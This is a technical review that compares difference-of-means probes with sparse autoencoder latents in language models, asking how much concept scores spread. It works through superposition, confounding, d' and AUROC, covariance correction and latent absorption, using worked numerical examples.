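# Sparse autoencoders, difference-of-means probes and the spread of concept projections in language models

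## What is being compared, and how spread is measured

Language models process text as long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. For example, a researcher might want to find how a model represents whether a news article is about sport. One old method, which takes little compute, averages the model's internal numbers over sport articles and subtracts their average over other articles. The result is a direction, and an article counts as more about sport the further it lies along that direction. A newer method, the sparse autoencoder, takes far more compute. It learns a large dictionary of candidate properties without any labels, and one entry may respond to sport.

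A weakness of the averaging method is that scores for sport articles vary, sometimes enough to overlap with scores for articles about politics or cookery. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which models represent more properties than their activations have dimensions, so a single direction also picks up other properties. If that is right, a sparse autoencoder, which is designed to separate these properties, might reduce the spread or at least explain it. A direct test would run both methods on the same articles, at the same layer of the same model, and report the spread for each. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the answer has to come from other evidence, some of it more relevant than the rest.

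### A direction in the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds an output to each one, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original embedding and the outputs of the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Below, h is the residual-stream vector of one token at one chosen layer. Researchers also call this vector an activation.

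Researchers look for meaning in directions because the individual coordinates of h need not mean anything. Rotating the whole space, and the layers' weights to match, would give a model that behaves identically. The projection of h onto a direction w of length one is the dot product w·h, which measures how far h extends along w and serves as the concept's score.

"Concept" here means a property that people label in text, such as "is about sport". A feature is a property that the model represents, and much of the literature assumes that each feature has its own direction. Concepts may not match features. Sport could be one feature, several loosely related features (match reports, transfers, injuries, stadium finance), or no feature at all.

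The difference-of-means direction is simple to state:

w = (mean of h over sport articles) − (mean of h over other articles)

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, calls the difference of means DiffMean; other papers call it "mass-mean". *AXBENCH* rescales w to length one and scores each token by w·h. Adding a multiple of w to h also pushes the model's output towards the concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studies this use.

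An article has hundreds of tokens, and each gets its own score. Wu and colleagues define a passage's score as the maximum over its tokens when they set out the task, but as the mean when they report results. Braun and colleagues avoid the choice by reading only the answer token of a multiple-choice prompt. One strong mention of a penalty shoot-out can raise the maximum sharply but has much less effect on the mean, so the same w can give quite different spreads on the same articles. A fair comparison between methods has to pool the token scores in the same way for both.

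### The sparse autoencoder and its two directions

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes out one common design in full. With the notation above it reads:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix with many more rows than h has dimensions and adds a bias, which gives one number for each unit of the dictionary (a "latent"). JumpReLU then keeps each number that is above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, each latent has its own learned threshold. A latent "fires" when its value is nonzero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector per latent, weighted by that latent's value. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus λ times the number of latents that fire (the L0 norm).

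This loss has no term for sport, so if a sport latent exists, someone has to find it after training, either by reading the texts on which it fires or by testing latents against labelled articles.

Each latent has two directions, its row in the encoder matrix and its column in the decoder matrix. Wu and colleagues detect a concept with the encoder row and steer with the decoder column. The two can differ because the encoder row can cancel the overlap from other concepts. Suppose sport has the direction (1, 0) and money has (0.6, 0.8), and an article contains an amount s of sport and m of money. The decoder column should be (1, 0), since that is what sport contributes to the activation. But projecting the article onto it gives s + 0.6m, so money raises the sport score. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) gives exactly s, because the money terms cancel.

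"The autoencoder's sport score" could mean the latent's value after the threshold, the encoder's linear output before the threshold, or a projection onto the decoder column. Overlapping features affect a projection onto the decoder column just as they affect a projection onto the difference of means. We therefore can't tell how the latent's activations behave just from knowing that its decoder column points in much the same direction as a difference of means.

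### Why raw variance will not do

Within-group variance is the variance of the score among articles that share a label. For any linear score it follows from the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in that group. An article's deviation from the group's average score is w·(h − μ), where μ is the group mean, and the average square of that deviation is

wᵀΣw

This applies to the difference of means, the decoder projection and the encoder's output before the threshold. After the threshold, the score is not linear in h, so one has to compute the variance from the scores.

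This number can't be compared directly between the two methods because it depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but leaves the ranking of the articles unchanged. Fixing w at length one sets the scale for the difference of means, but a latent has no natural units. Under the loss above, doubling a latent's encoder row, bias and threshold while halving its decoder column gives the same reconstruction with the same number of active latents, but quadruples the latent's variance. A convention, such as unit-length decoder columns, is needed to fix the scale, and even then values at different layers may not be comparable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the learned thresholds for Gemma 2 2B, and they appear to rise with depth. Since a latent must exceed its threshold to fire, active latents in later layers would tend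 to have larger values whatever the concept.

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. It selects the latents that best distinguish positive from negative examples, amplifies them, and computes the concept direction from the reconstructed activations. Its selection score divides the gap between the group means by the sum of the group variances. The gap scales with the units and the variance with their square, so multiplying a latent's activations by ten cuts its score to a tenth. Dividing by a standard deviation would have avoided this.

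That ratio is the discriminability index, d'. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives it as

d' = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where the plus and minus mark the two groups of projected examples. Rescaling or shifting a score leaves d' alone. Braun and colleagues present their projections in an equivalent way: they rescale each one so that the group means sit at 1 and −1. The gap is then always 2, and the pooled standard deviation is 2/d'. In those units, "narrower" has a definite meaning.

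Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks concepts through the layers of 35 models. Henry points out that the raw distance between group means is misleading when some layers are more diffuse than others, and divides it by the total within-group scatter. The result differs from d' because that total includes scatter in every dimension, most of which has no effect on the score. With 2,500 dimensions and equal variance in each, Henry's measure would be one-fiftieth of d' along the same line. Henry states that the measure need not track how well a linear classifier could separate the groups.

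Among linear scores, projection onto the linear discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) with Σ pooled over both groups, gives the highest possible d'. Braun notes that this direction coincides with the difference of means when the scatter is the same in all directions. A latent's output before the threshold is also linear, so its d' cannot exceed this maximum. If a latent has a higher d' than the difference of means, part of the improvement may therefore come from a better choice of direction, which could be computed without an autoencoder given labels and enough data.

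### AUROC and its link to d'

Most benchmarks instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sport article scores above a randomly chosen non-sport article, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged.

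When both groups are Gaussian with equal variance, the two measures carry the same information. Subtract the score of a random other article from that of a random sport article. The difference is Gaussian, its mean is the gap, and its variance is twice the within-group variance. The chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A d' of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d' of 2 to 0.92. At the low end, *Dissociation of Attentional State and Behavioral Outcome Using Local Field Potentials*, a neuroscience paper that uses the same relation, matches a d' of 0.3 with 0.58. At the high end the scale flattens out. Going from a d' of 3 to a d' of 4 shrinks the spread by a quarter relative to the gap, yet AUROC only moves from 0.983 to 0.998. A benchmark on which everything scores above 0.95 could miss a real narrowing.

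Both measures must also be computed on examples that were not used to choose the direction. The difference of means uses the labels, so it partly fits the noise in its training sample. If two groups of 250 examples are drawn from the same distribution, with equal, independent noise in each of 4,000 dimensions, the difference of means still separates those examples with a d' of about 5.7. Real activations concentrate their variance in far fewer dimensions, so the inflation should be much milder, but it favours whichever method used the labels. Choosing the best of 65,000 latents on the same examples used to score it inflates its score in the same way.

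### Silent latents

Sparse autoencoders add another complication because most of their latents are exactly zero on most inputs. One of the autoencoders in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, has 65,536 latents, of which about 70 (0.1 per cent) are active on a typical token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the best results on a set of over 100 classification tasks with around 200 of 32,768 latents active (0.6 per cent).

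A latent that never fires has zero variance, and one that rarely fires can also have low variance, so low variance alone is weak evidence that a latent separates two groups of text. For example, a latent for cricket might take the value 10 on 2% of sport articles and 0 on all other articles. Its variance would be 1.96 among sport articles and 0 among the others. A difference-of-means score on the same articles might have a variance of 4 in each group, with the group means 4 apart. The cricket latent has lower variance in both groups but separates them far less well, with a d' of 0.2 against 2 and an AUROC of 0.51 against 0.92.

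Even d' can mislead here, because the groups are far from Gaussian. Suppose a latent fires with equal strength on 60% of sport articles and never on anything else. (It may miss the other 40% because of absorption, where a more specific latent, such as one for tennis, fires instead on some of them.) Its d' is 1.73, which the formula converts to an AUROC of 0.89. The true AUROC is 0.80, because the sport articles it misses tie at zero with everything outside sport. d' can also understate separation. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* shows that for two well-separated Gaussian groups with very different spreads, the version of d' above can fall short of the best achievable separation by nearly 30%. A report on a latent should therefore give its firing rate in each group alongside d' and AUROC.

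The threshold can also cause some of the narrowing. It sets small values to zero, and if those values come mostly from non-sport articles, that group's variance falls sharply. Applying a threshold to a difference-of-means score could have a similar effect.

### Two things "resolve" could mean

The suggestion that sparse autoencoders might resolve the spread of a concept's scores could mean that a latent gives a tighter score than the difference of means does, which this report calls narrowing. The test for narrowing is whether the latent has a higher d' than the difference of means on held-out articles, with AUROC as a check.

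They could also mean attribution: keep the old direction, accept its spread, and trace that spread to identifiable latents. Perhaps the sport articles with unusually high scores are the ones about money. The decoder makes this a matter of bookkeeping. Write dᵢ for the decoder column of latent i, fᵢ for its activation and ε for whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Then

w·h = Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·b_dec + w·ε

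Each term's share of the variance is its covariance with the total. Some shares may be negative, but they add up exactly, even for a useless dictionary. Attribution succeeds only if a manageable number of latents account for most of the variance, people can say what those latents respond to, and little of the variance comes from ε.

A sparse autoencoder could explain the scatter along the difference-of-means direction without containing a good sport latent, or the reverse. Its latents for money and injuries might account for most of the scatter among sport articles, while no single latent detects sport as well as the difference of means. Or it might contain a latent that activates consistently on sport articles and stays inactive on others, while the scatter along the difference-of-means direction is split between thousands of tiny contributions and a large reconstruction error.

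## Theory: why one direction picks up several features

### The superposition hypothesis

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, would explain this, because the model can't give each feature its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the hypothesis in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* and demonstrated the effect in small networks. They credit earlier interpretability papers with the idea and relate it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

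A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with D. A model can therefore represent far more than D features, each with its own direction. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. As Elhage and colleagues put it, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating". Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because a feature only interferes with others when it is active.

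In one toy-model experiment, a network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so a projection onto one feature's direction also picks up almost a third of a neighbouring feature's strength. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model with equally important features, notes that directions have to overlap once the represented features outnumber the dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlaps as minimal at low compression and substantial at high compression.

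Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalize from their toy networks to real language models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), found suggestive evidence in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons in early layers each respond to many unrelated word sequences, and combinations of neurons represent compound words such as "social security". These neurons are inside the layers, though, and the difference of means usually comes from the residual stream. Mixed neurons are also weak evidence by themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that rotating two orthogonal features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, even though the features do not overlap.

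### Four sources of spread

Suppose that each activation is a sum of features:

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + e

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i in an article, vᵢ is its direction (of length one), and e is whatever the features leave out. Let Δᵢ be the mean of aᵢ over sport articles minus its mean over other articles. If e has the same mean in both groups, the difference of means is

δ = Σᵢ Δᵢvᵢ

So δ contains every feature whose average strength differs between the groups, whether or not it has anything to do with sport. Now rescale δ to length one, call the result w, and write cᵢ for w·vᵢ. An article's score is Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ + w·e. If e is uncorrelated with the features, the variance of that score within one group is

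Σᵢ cᵢ²Var(aᵢ) + 2Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢcⱼCov(aᵢ, aⱼ) + wᵀΣₑw

where Σₑ is the covariance of e. The first sum has one term per feature. The second has one term per pair of features, and these can be negative. For example, if articles that are strongly about sport tend to say little about money, the two features partly offset each other in the score.

Some of this variance is real variation in the concept. A match report is more about sport than a profile of a retired player who now runs a vineyard, so a good measure of sport should score it higher. A better direction can't reduce this variation relative to the gap between the groups, because the same feature produces both.

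The rest of the variance depends on which other features have a nonzero cᵢ. Expanding w gives

cᵢ = (Δᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Δⱼ vⱼ·vᵢ) / ‖δ‖

The sum over j is interference, in which feature i affects the score because its direction overlaps with those of features that differ between the groups. The Δᵢ term is confounding, in which feature i is itself more common in one group and so becomes part of the mean difference. Confounding would widen the scores even if every feature had its own dimension, so superposition can't fully explain the spread.

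The choice of negative examples determines which features a probe confounds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, the probe can't distinguish "is a politician" from "is political". If it instead contains politicians' names and random tokens, the probe can't distinguish "is a politician" from "is a person".

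Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 models. They suggest that a model might also represent whether two words are closely associated. In statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the words are more closely associated when the statement is true, but inserting "not" reverses this. Training on both sets of statements should cancel the association feature out of the mean difference. Doing so did improve generalization, although for the city statements most of the gain was on other statements containing "not". The cancellation affects only the means. Association still varies among the true statements, probably more than before, because they now include negated ones. This variation would widen the spread of scores if the association direction overlapped with the truth direction.

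Sampling error is the remaining source. Researchers estimate the two means from limited data, so the estimated direction includes noise. The expected squared length of this noise is the total within-group variance times (1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the group sizes. Suppose the true δ would give a d' of 3 and the activations have equal, independent noise in each of 4,000 dimensions. With 250 examples per group, the estimated direction gives a d' of about 1.4 on new articles, and with 2,500 per group it gives about 2.6. In this idealized case the spread stays the same and the gap shrinks, which lowers d' just as a wider spread would. The loss should be milder for real activations.

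### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, sport has the direction (1, 0). Its strength has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in sport articles, and is zero in other articles. Money has the direction (0.3, 0.954), so it overlaps with sport about as much as neighbours in the pentagon overlap with each other. It is present in 50% of sport articles and 30% of the others, always with a strength of 2. Among sport articles, its presence is independent of sport's strength.

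The mean strength of money differs by 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, so

δ = 2(1, 0) + 0.4(0.3, 0.954) = (2.12, 0.38)

The vector δ has length 2.15, and rescaling it to unit length gives w = (0.984, 0.177). In the score, sport has a weight of 0.984 and money has a weight of 0.464. The weight of money is larger than the overlap of 0.3 because money also contributes to δ directly.

Among sport articles, the strength of sport has a variance of 0.16 and contributes 0.984² × 0.16 = 0.155 to the variance of the score. The strength of money has a variance of 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and contributes 0.464² × 1 = 0.216. Money therefore accounts for 58% of the score's variance among sport articles and all of it among other articles, but only 9% of the gap between the group means.

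In this example, interference lowers d' more than confounding does. With interference alone, money is equally common in both groups, at 40%, but its direction still overlaps with sport's. It then accounts for 35% of the variance among sport articles, and d' is 4.9. With confounding alone, the two directions are orthogonal but money's rates still differ between the groups. It then accounts for 20% of the variance, and d' is 6.1. With both, d' is 4.1. With other numbers, confounding could easily have the larger effect.

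The variance of 0.37 for sport articles' scores assumes that the strengths of sport and money are independent among those articles. If the two had a correlation of 0.3, the covariance term would raise the variance to 0.48. A correlation of −0.3 would lower it to 0.26.

There are better directions than the difference of means:

| Direction | Gap between means | Standard deviation, sport articles | Standard deviation, other articles | d' |
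|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.15 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 4.1 |
| Sport's own direction, (1, 0) | 2.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 5.3 |
| Orthogonal to money, (0.954, −0.3) | 1.91 | 0.38 | 0 | 7.1 |

The difference of means has the largest gap, since no other direction of length one separates the means further. But sport's own direction has less spread, and the direction orthogonal to money has no interference. The orthogonal direction's gap is about a tenth smaller than that of the difference of means, and its pooled standard deviation is roughly half as large.

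AUROC would barely reflect these differences, because it is above 0.999 in all three cases. With a less clear-cut concept, the same relative narrowing could matter a lot for detection.

### Correcting for covariance

Choosing a direction orthogonal to money requires knowing the direction that represents money. The linear discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹δ, requires only labelled articles and gives almost the same result, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions along which articles with the same label vary a lot. In the example, it is (0.959, −0.284), with a d' of 7.08. The exactly orthogonal direction has a slightly lower d' of 7.07 because it ignores money, which is weak evidence that an article is about sport.

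A sparse autoencoder latent that perfectly recovered the strength of sport would also have a d' of 7.07. In this example, it would beat the difference of means by a wide margin but only match the linear discriminant direction. The linear discriminant is therefore a necessary baseline.

Marks and Tegmark use this correction. Their "mass-mean probe" scores an activation by δ·h, and a second version uses δᵀΣ⁻¹h, which they identify as linear discriminant analysis. They motivate the correction much as above, by interference from non-orthogonal features. They apply it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use the plain probe. This seems sensible, because the correction depends on how the nuisance features varied in the training data. If the articles in a new dataset vary in some other respect, such as the weather, the correction will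 not necessarily suppress it.

A direction with less spread may also describe the concept less accurately. The direction orthogonal to money separates the groups best, but it isn't the direction the model uses for sport. Marks and Tegmark found something similar when they tried to make the model treat false statements as true by adding probe directions to the statements' activations. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions learned from the city statements, the plain difference of means produced 77% of the full effect. Logistic regression, which would find the linear discriminant direction given unlimited Gaussian data with equal covariances, produced 13%. In the 70B model the two were nearly equal, at 58% and 55%.

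*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proves that the linear discriminant direction coincides with the difference of means exactly when δ is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance. Otherwise, the cosine between them is at least the smallest eigenvalue divided by the largest. This bound is weak. In the example it is 0.08, while the actual cosine is 0.89. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the bound would be even lower for them.

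The correction also needs a good estimate of Σ, which has about 8 million distinct entries when activations have 4,000 dimensions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows that when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, the estimated covariance becomes nearly singular, and inverting it strongly amplifies noise in directions with little variance. One remedy is shrinkage, which makes the estimated variances less extreme before inverting. In that paper, shrinkage improved average performance on two of the three datasets, but not by a statistically significant amount. A corrected baseline built on a few hundred examples without such a remedy could easily do worse than the plain difference of means, which would make a sparse autoencoder look better than it is.

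### Groups that differ in variance

Pooling the covariance assumes that both groups have the same covariance, but in the example the variance along the difference of means is 0.37 among sport articles and 0.18 among the others. The sport feature varies only where it is present, and a feature present half the time varies more than one present 30% of the time. We would expect unequal variances whenever features switch on and off at different rates.

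Pham and colleagues build this into what they call a Gaussian superposition model. An activation is again a sum of feature strengths times directions of length one, plus noise, with more features than dimensions. Within each group, every strength follows a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, independently of the other features. The variance of a projection within group g is then

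Σₖ σ²g,ₖ(w·vₖ)² + σ²

where σ²g,ₖ is the variance of feature k in that group and σ² is the noise variance. This is the earlier formula without its covariance terms.

In this model, the difference of means leaves out any feature whose average is the same in both groups. Suppose that sport articles are either jubilant or despairing, other articles are neutral, and tone averages zero in both groups. Tone then contributes nothing to δ, even though a strong tone of either kind is good evidence that an article is about sport. If the tone direction overlaps with w, tone widens the spread of scores for sport articles only.

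To capture such differences, Pham and colleagues multiply the activations by a random matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each result, and take the difference of means of the transformed values. A nonlinear function can turn a difference in variance into a difference in mean. For example, the absolute value of tone would be higher on average for sport articles. They prove a lower bound on the extra signal this gives, but the bound is positive only if the total variance gap between the groups is large compared with the distance between their means. It is not positive in the sport and money example, where the variance gap is 0.32 and the means are 2.15 apart. Gaps with opposite signs also cancel in the total, so it can be zero even when the groups differ in many features.

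The model's other assumptions are convenient but doubtful for language. The paper acknowledges that it replaces the sparse feature strengths of the original hypothesis with Gaussian ones, and that assuming independence rules out covariance between features. In sport articles, for example, money and transfers presumably do occur together.

### More features than one direction can cancel

With only sport and money, there were as many dimensions as features, so one direction could give a score for sport that was unaffected by money. We now add a third feature, injury, with the direction (0.3, −0.954) and the same strength and frequencies as money. A score is unaffected by money only if its direction is a multiple of (0.954, −0.3), and unaffected by injury only if its direction is a multiple of (0.954, 0.3). No direction is a multiple of both, so every linear score for sport picks up money, injury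 or both.

The best compromise is the difference of means. The second coordinates of money and injury cancel, leaving δ = (2.24, 0), which is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance. The correction therefore doesn't change the direction, and d' is 4.5. A perfect measure of sport would still have a d' of 7.07, so here, unlike before, a sparse autoencoder could beat every linear score.

Shi and colleagues give a general version of this limit. If n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear method of reading all of them from D dimensions loses at least n − D features' worth of variance in total. This limit applies to reconstructing all the feature strengths together, so it doesn't directly give the d' of any particular concept.

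To estimate roughly how large the interference could be in a model, suppose it has 20,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, each present in 0.5% of tokens, independently and with strength 1. About 100 features are then active at a time. By a standard bound that Shi and colleagues review, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others must add up to at least 9 on average. Random directions would give about 10, so choosing the directions optimally would reduce the interference only slightly. The interference then has a variance of about 0.045, which limits d' for a typical feature to about 4.7. If the overlaps are spread evenly over all directions, the covariance correction can't improve on this.

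These numbers are invented, and the limit scales with the square root of D divided by the number of active features. Still, many small, random overlaps would be unlikely to explain a measured d' well below 4 unless several hundred features were active at once. More plausible explanations would be real variation in the concept, or features that are strong, closely aligned with the concept, correlated with each other or confounded with the labels.

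All of these limits apply to linear scores, and a nonlinear score can do better. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features are stored in one dimension, in opposite directions, and each is present with probability p. The best linear score explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A score that sets negative values to zero explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 89% when p is 0.1, and is wrong only when both features are present and cancel.

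Something similar works for sport. Money and injury push the second coordinate of h in opposite directions, so its size shows when exactly one of them is present. The score

h₁ − 0.314|h₂|

where h₁ and h₂ are the two coordinates, subtracts exactly the amount that a single nuisance feature adds. It fails when both are present, because then they cancel in h₂ and add 1.2 to h₁. If sport is absent, the result is the same activation as for an article with a sport strength of 1.2 and neither nuisance, so no method could tell the two apart.

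Whether the nonlinear score beats the best linear one depends on how often features occur together. At the original rates, money and injury are both present in a quarter of sport articles, and the nonlinear score has a d' of 4.2, slightly worse than the best linear score. If each is present in only 10% of articles in both groups, the nonlinear score has a d' of 6.5, against 5.3 for the best linear score. A sparse autoencoder also applies a nonlinearity, its threshold, and has to learn the directions from unlabelled data.

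## Theory and known-feature experiments: when a sparse autoencoder narrows the spread and when it widens it

### What the encoder and the threshold can do

In the example with sport, money and injury, the difference of means is the best linear score, but its d' is only 4.5, against 7.07 for a perfect measure of sport. A sparse autoencoder could close some of that gap by tilting its encoder row away from features that overlap with sport, or by using its threshold to set weak interference to zero. Tilting doesn't help in this example, because turning the row away from money turns it towards injury, so any improvement has to come from the threshold.

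Among non-sport articles, the score is 0.6 when only one of money and injury is present and 1.2 when both are. A JumpReLU threshold just above 1.2 sets all of these scores to zero, which removes the non-sport group's variance. It also sets to zero the scores of about 0.6% of sport articles, which fall below the threshold. Overall, d' rises from 4.5 to 6.1.

The two groups are no easier to tell apart, despite the apparent large gain. AUROC falls slightly, from 0.9995 to 0.997, because the sport articles set to zero now tie with all the others. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent never decreases as its encoder's linear output increases, so the threshold can create ties but can't reorder articles. The gain also doesn't require an autoencoder, since the encoder row here is the same as the difference of means. The threshold barely changes the spread among sport articles, where money and injury still raise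 and lower the scores.

The effect also depends on the kind of threshold. JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged, while a plain ReLU with a bias of −1.2 subtracts 1.2 from each of them. This subtraction shrinks the gap between the groups to 1.4 and lowers d' to 3.4, which is worse than with no threshold. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest outputs on each token, so whether a latent is kept depends on the other latents, and the order of the articles can change.

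### The limits of a one-step encoder

Computing the nonlinear score from the previous section, h₁ − 0.314|h₂|, means first estimating how much money or injury is present and then correcting the sport score. A standard encoder computes every latent directly from the activation, without this second step, so it can't adjust the sport latent based on whether the money latent fired. Sparse coding, the older method that sparse autoencoders approximate, searches for the best combination of latents separately for each input. The accuracy lost by using a fixed encoder instead is called the amortization gap.

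O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap can't be zero under fairly general conditions. They assume that up to K of N features are active at once, with K at least 2, and that the activations have fewer than N dimensions but enough for compressed sensing to recover the features' strengths. A one-step encoder can't recover all of these strengths, because its N linear outputs lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the activations, and thresholding each output separately can't turn that subspace into all the correct answers. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap would vanish only if the encoder were expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation.

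The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, so O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They report the average correlation between each feature's true strength and the matching latent. A correlation of ρ means that a share 1 − ρ² of the latent's variance has no linear relation to the feature.

Adding a hidden layer of 1,024 units to encoders trained directly on the true strengths raised the correlation by about 0.1. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the strengths, a hidden layer barely helped, but sparse coding did more than 10% better than the other methods. The strengths in these tests came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half were negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, they couldn't output negative values, which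 could explain part of sparse coding's lead.

The effect of a better encoder in a language model is less clear. On layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues asked a language model to explain what each latent responds to and then to predict from the explanation where it would fire. The median F1 (which combines precision and recall) was 0.83 with a hidden layer in the encoder and about 0.6 without one. Sparse coding did no better than the standard encoder, which they attribute to poor training. The higher F1 with a hidden layer shows that the firing was easier to describe, but not that the scores were less spread out.

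A more powerful search can also fit noise. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations and known features, includes autoencoders that pick latents by matching pursuit, a sparse coding algorithm. These autoencoders explained more variance at high superposition, which the paper interprets as overfitting to the interference.

### Effective interference

Two directions can overlap without causing any trouble if their latents never fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between latents i and j as

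Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × mean of fᵢfⱼ

where dᵢ is a decoder column of length one and fᵢ is the latent's activation. It equals the overlap, times how often both latents fire, times the average product of their values when they do. If two latents with an overlap of 0.3 fire together on 2% of tokens and the product averages 4, their effective interference is 0.024. A pair with an overlap of 0.6 that never fires together has none.

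Costa and Tolooshams analyse how an encoder can handle this interference. They start with a design that has no bias and in which each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column. Training then pushes the directions of latents that fire together towards right angles. Adding a bias lets the encoder subtract the average interference, and varying the length of the encoder row lets the encoder scale the response down. An encoder direction that differs from the decoder direction can cancel interference from particular latents.

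Of these adjustments, only making the directions more orthogonal or separating the encoder from the decoder can change d' before the threshold is applied. Adding a bias only shifts the scores, and changing a direction's length only rescales them.

The experiments trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit on active latents across a batch) and Matryoshka, described below. In the restricted design, overall overlap between decoder columns rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak, so training separated the latents that fire together while the others overlapped.

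With separate encoder directions, latents that often fired together strongly tended to have decoder columns pointing in similar directions, but each latent's encoder row responded very little to the other's decoder column. Interactions between latents, counting both positive and negative ones, made up roughly 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstruction. A projection onto a decoder column should include much of this interaction, while the latent's own encoder avoids most of it. This is the best evidence that encoders tilt away from overlapping directions.

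However, the measure describes interactions between learned latents, which may not match the model's features. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that detecting splitting or absorption requires other evidence. Absorption can even make effective interference look better. If a general latent stays off whenever a specific one fires, the two never fire together, so their effective interference is zero.

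### The cost of missed cases

Suppose that a latent fires on a share r of sport articles, and that its values have mean μ and standard deviation σ when it fires. Its mean over all sport articles is rμ, and its variance is

rσ² + r(1 − r)μ²

The first term is the variation among articles on which the latent fires. The second comes from the difference between articles where it fires and articles where it doesn't, and it grows with the square of the latent's strength. If the latent never fires on non-sport articles, its AUROC is (1 + r)/2, because the sport articles it misses tie with all the non-sport ones.

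The table uses the strength of sport from the earlier examples, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.4, and assumes that the latent is zero on all other articles.

| Share of sport articles on which the latent fires | Variance | d' | AUROC implied by d' | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16 | 7.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.34 | 4.6 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 33% | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
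| 14% | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

A latent that misses 5% of sport articles but is otherwise perfect has about the same d' as the difference of means in the example with money and injury, so those misses lower d' about as much as all the interference in that example. The latent's AUROC is clearly worse, at 0.975 against 0.9995. Whether a latent narrows the spread may therefore depend more on how many cases it misses than on how well it removes interference.

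### Splitting and absorption

A latent can miss cases because of splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active latents favours the larger dictionary's solution. If the shapes are equally common, the "blue square" latent fires on a third of blue things and has an AUROC of 0.67 as a detector of blue.

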